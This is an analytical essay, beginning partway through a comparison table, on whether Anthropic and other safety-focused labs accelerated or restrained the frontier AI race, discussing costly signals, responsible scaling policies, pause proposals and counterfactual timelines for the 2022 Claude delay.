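| Carried on | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No end date; no customers | Anthropic updated Mythos and Fable six weeks later |
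| Evidence does not say | Anthropic releases Claude 3, March 2024 | No wait | OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks later, with no known link |
| Evidence does not say | Google releases Gemini 3, November 2025 | No wait | OpenAI moved resources and soon launched GPT-5.2, but its earlier schedule is unknown |
| Evidence does not say | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Followed the August pause; cybersecurity customers first | Anthropic reportedly weighed a launch in response and released Opus 5.5, but its earlier schedule is unknown |
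| Evidence does not say | Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | At least six weeks; model not yet trained | Too recent to judge |

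## The case that safety-focused labs sped up rivals, and the replies

Critics say that safety-focused labs sped up the AI race, or even started it. No company is known to have held back a model since 2024 because a competitor was doing so, which counts against the labs' main defence that their example improves how others behave. The two sides often compare what happened with different alternatives, so they can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about who is to blame.

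### Restraint as a costly signal

In October 2023 CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*. In this paper, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how governments and companies can convince others of their intentions in AI. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. They distinguished four kinds:

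- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for instance by building test facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender will have to pay later, for instance by submitting to continued checks.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can earn some of the money back, for instance by making its models easier to interpret.

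One of their examples was Anthropic's decision not to release Claude until another company had a similar product. They counted it as an instalment cost, because Anthropic accepted a possible loss of future revenue and wasn't trying to recover it by gaining market share. They thought it showed that Anthropic didn't want to join the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

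This argument can hold even if the delay slowed nobody down in 2022. A lab that has given up money for safety is easier to believe when it later promises to be careful, and rivals who believe it have less reason to cut their own testing. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 OpenAI paper on racing, makes a similar point in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He writes that competitors want to know that others are taking precautions so that they needn't cut corners to keep up.

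But the delay fits CSET's definition poorly. Anthropic had made no public promise in 2022 that it could have broken. It disclosed the delay only in March 2023, after the delay had ended, so rivals could not have been reassured by it before then. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional, and that how a developer reveals a capability matters as well as whether it does. By Reuters' account, OpenAI heard a rumour about Claude itself, which unintentionally signalled Anthropic's capability but not its restraint.

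Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the paper. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times that November that he had emailed colleagues to say he had reprimanded her. He complained that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He considered this dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis but later told the board she wished she had phrased things better.

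In the reported parts of the email, Altman objected to the damage but did not dispute the facts. He isn't known to have argued that nobody cut corners after ChatGPT, or that he had to act because of Claude. His reaction shows that the head of a rival lab cared which company looked safer, but it is poor evidence on whether Anthropic's restraint worked.

The paper then became part of a larger conflict. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). The former director Tasha McCauley gave related testimony at the Musk trial in 2026. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. A person familiar with Altman's view told The New Yorker that Altman had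 been "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. At the trial, Toner attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour rather than any one action, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). The dispute over the paper contributed to the directors' distrust of Altman but did not by itself cause his dismissal.

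Even a convincing signal can become outdated. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard signaling theory assumes the sender's aims stay the same, although leaders and their goals can change. An aggressive sender may also behave well for a while if it expects a large enough gain later.

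They write about governments, but companies change too. Anthropic had about 50 employees when it held Claude back. It now has public shareholders and more than 5,000 employees (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Holden Karnofsky, who argued for loosening Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, was not at the company when it made the original commitments, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

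A more cynical reading is that a company loses very little by withholding a model. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, describes a "scare, hype, release" routine that has supposedly been running for seven years. If so, publicity makes up for some of the lost sales. In CSET's terms, those lost sales would be a reducible cost, and withholding a model would be a weaker signal than Imbrie and colleagues supposed. This suspicion is more plausible for Mythos, which Anthropic described in a long public report while restricting access, than for the first Claude, which it kept quiet about.

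### Talent, methods and a rival to beat

In March 2026, Max Tegmark blamed AI companies in general for the race. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios, saying they had spent years stalling any broad and meaningful regulation. If the law had required every developer to test its models before release, none of them could have gained time by skipping the tests.

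Critics on AI safety forums make a more technical case that starts before Anthropic existed. Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan worked on GPT-3 with him and then helped him found Anthropic. Kaplan and Amodei were also among the researchers who established the scaling laws. These critics argue that some of the people who most feared a race had developed much of the method behind it. By leaving OpenAI, they also gave it a competitor that knew the method just as well, and Amazon and Google later funded that competitor to build larger models.

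OpenAI's charter partly addressed rivalry between safety-focused labs by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that this clause was Amodei's top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, and that he learned as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger with such a project. If so, the clause had lost much of its force before Anthropic was founded.

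The usual reply is that other companies had the technology and would have released it anyway. Google had LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind had Gopher and Sparrow. Altman's 2022 email to his board, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that OpenAI was also watching Stability AI.

However, a company that had a chatbot would not necessarily release it. Google kept LaMDA from the general public for well over a year. Even OpenAI's employees saw little in ChatGPT. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, as quoted by Willison. Another company with the same prototype might not have released it. The reply therefore depends on when another company would have released a chatbot. At Google's earlier pace, a general chatbot might have arrived in late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT. A start-up would quite possibly have released one sooner, but how much sooner is a guess.

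The reply is a stronger defense of Anthropic than of OpenAI, which launched the product that set off Google's emergency. It also doesn't answer Tegmark's complaint, because if several companies were able to release similar systems, a law covering all of them would have been more useful.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. Amodei says it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when this was politically risky, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in October 2026, Anthropic faced a backlash over a leaked federal bill it had drafted, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Tegmark's counterfactual is also uncertain, because legislators might have refused to act even if every lab had asked them to.

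### The race to the top

Amodei gave his fullest recent defence of Anthropic on 21 October 2026, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He argued, in a passage Constantin quotes, that a company can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by proving that responsible development is possible. He added that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sets out Calvin's nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the weakened scaling policy. Amodei described the spending as ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better, including the leaked bill.

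He then gave nine examples of his own, all decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. His list is good evidence that Anthropic makes sacrifices, but a race to the top also requires rivals to copy them, and by his own account they have not copied two of the nine. He believes Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to firms controlled from China. Its safeguards against biological weapons also block many harmless questions from scientists, and competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones.

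In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described one way that rivals come to copy responsible practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible because a few labs compete for the same researchers. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but cautions that candidates who want to impress Anthropic have a reason to cite its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much such practices matter in hiring.

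Mowshowitz's larger objection is that a lab at the frontier pushes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also argues that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei has acknowledged that being ahead "accelerates the field". The two men disagree mainly about how dangerous the technology is. If careful engineering can make AI safe, spreading it is worth some extra speed, but if it can't, most of the harm comes from the extra speed.

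The second view has gained ground among Anthropic's former allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a company that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

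### Whether rivals copied the safety policies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tie stronger safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. According to Mowshowitz, it also credits the policy with getting such frameworks into SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later on. Even CA23 (2026), who calls the company's approach deeply flawed in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

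The order of publication supports Anthropic's argument, but the other labs were also under pressure from governments, which wanted such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a few days after DeepMind's framework came out, 16 companies each promised to publish one. OpenAI and Google might have written something similar for the summit even if Anthropic had published nothing, though perhaps later and with less detail.

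Rivals have been less consistent about keeping to strict rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, which had set the example, loosened its own rules ten months later by making its promise to delay dangerous models depend on having a significant lead.

OpenAI did worse with a separate promise, made in mid-2023, to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, saying that management did not intend to give it the promised resources, according to Hetzner. OpenAI then disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

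OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which it tied to the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its framework, is probably the best single piece of evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI had adopted the kind of policy its competitor Anthropic pioneered, and then accepted a delay under it. The break-in at Hugging Face might have led to a pause even without a framework, though, and no comparable delay is known at Google DeepMind.

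By then Anthropic had given up its own unconditional commitment. Its 2026 policy describes both what the company will do alone and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz's second article on the policy cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's test, which is that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed if the company doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is ahead. Mowshowitz also expects the change to make agreements between labs harder, since other companies now have less reason to rely on each other's promises.

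Toner had reached a similar conclusion by 2024. Seven months after the costly-signals paper, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This is compatible with the paper's position, because a company can show real restraint once and still be unable to keep it up for years under pressure from investors and competitors.

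### Handing over the lead

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued the opposite when the company changed its policy. He told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. In the policy, Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research.

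Recent events support half of this argument. When OpenAI or Anthropic held back a model between 2024 and 2026, the other carried on, but the lab that waited stayed in the race. Anthropic gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting in 2022, according to Amodei, yet four years later it had more revenue than OpenAI. It also restricted Mythos for about four months and remained at the frontier. A permanent halt would be different, but these cases suggest that a lab can withstand a delay of several months more easily than Kaplan's argument implies.

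Any lab can also make this argument. OpenAI can say that stopping would give Anthropic the lead, and both can say the same about China. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless, a claim Mowshowitz criticises in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Each company may be right about its rivals, but the result is still a race that all of them say they would rather avoid. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a long-standing advocate of halting superintelligence development, is unsure whether it is acceptable for a lab to build dangerous technology because it expects to be more careful than others. But he thinks a lab that does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force it to.

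The writer Scott Alexander defended a version of Kaplan's position in November 2026. He supports working for a global pause but opposes the demand that safety-minded companies stop, and that their employees resign, regardless of what everyone else does. He thinks the attempt at a global pause will probably fail, and if it does, he wants the people who understand the dangers to be inside the leading labs. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason not to stop. He also thinks researchers who resign and raise the alarm have clearly had an effect.

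If all labs agreed to slow down by the same amount, none would lose ground to the others. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

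A company gives up little by offering this kind of support until others agree. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's June proposal "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Governments have so far given the companies little reason to expect an agreement. After Amodei proposed pacing AI development in September, President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

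In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. It was therefore prepared to wait four to six times as long if its American rivals had to wait too. If Anthropic meant both figures seriously, that ratio roughly measures how much competition reduced its caution.

### The choice of baseline

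The dispute about 2022 looks different depending on the comparison used. The illustrative example below assumes that a public release of Claude would have started the race as ChatGPT's did, that the rumour about Claude determined when ChatGPT came out, and that OpenAI would otherwise have waited to launch its chatbot with GPT-4.

| What Anthropic might have done instead | When the public race would have begun | Effect of what Anthropic actually did |
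|---|---|---|
| Launched Claude in August 2022 | 1 to 31 August 2022 | Race began 91 to 121 days later |
| Built no chatbot | 14 March 2023 | Race began 104 days earlier |

On the same facts and assumptions, Anthropic either delayed the race by three to four months or sped it up by about three and a half, depending on the comparison. Amodei compares holding Claude back with releasing it when he says that the delay probably gained the world a few months. People who say that Anthropic set off ChatGPT are comparing what happened with what would have happened without Anthropic.

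The right baseline depends on which decision is being judged. By August 2022 Claude existed, and Anthropic could only choose whether to release it. If the assumptions hold, keeping it private was the better choice for anyone who wanted the race to start later. Judging the earlier decision to build a frontier chatbot means comparing it with not building one, and by that comparison Anthropic made the race start sooner. A critic can therefore praise Anthropic for holding Claude back and still object to the strategy that made that restraint necessary.

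Both estimates shrink if their assumptions are uncertain. If there was only a 50% chance that the rumour determined when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and OpenAI would otherwise have launched it on the same day without the rumour, the average effect of building Claude falls from 104 days to 52. The gain from holding Claude back is also smaller if Anthropic had too few computers to make it a mass product, because a small launch might have alarmed OpenAI without starting a public race.

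Other baselines are possible. If Anthropic had built Claude without OpenAI hearing about it, the model might not have affected ChatGPT's release date, so part of the 104 days comes from the leak. If Amodei and his colleagues had never left OpenAI, there would have been no rumours about Claude, but OpenAI would have kept some of the people who built GPT-3. It might then have launched a chatbot later because it lacked a rival, or sooner because it had a stronger team.
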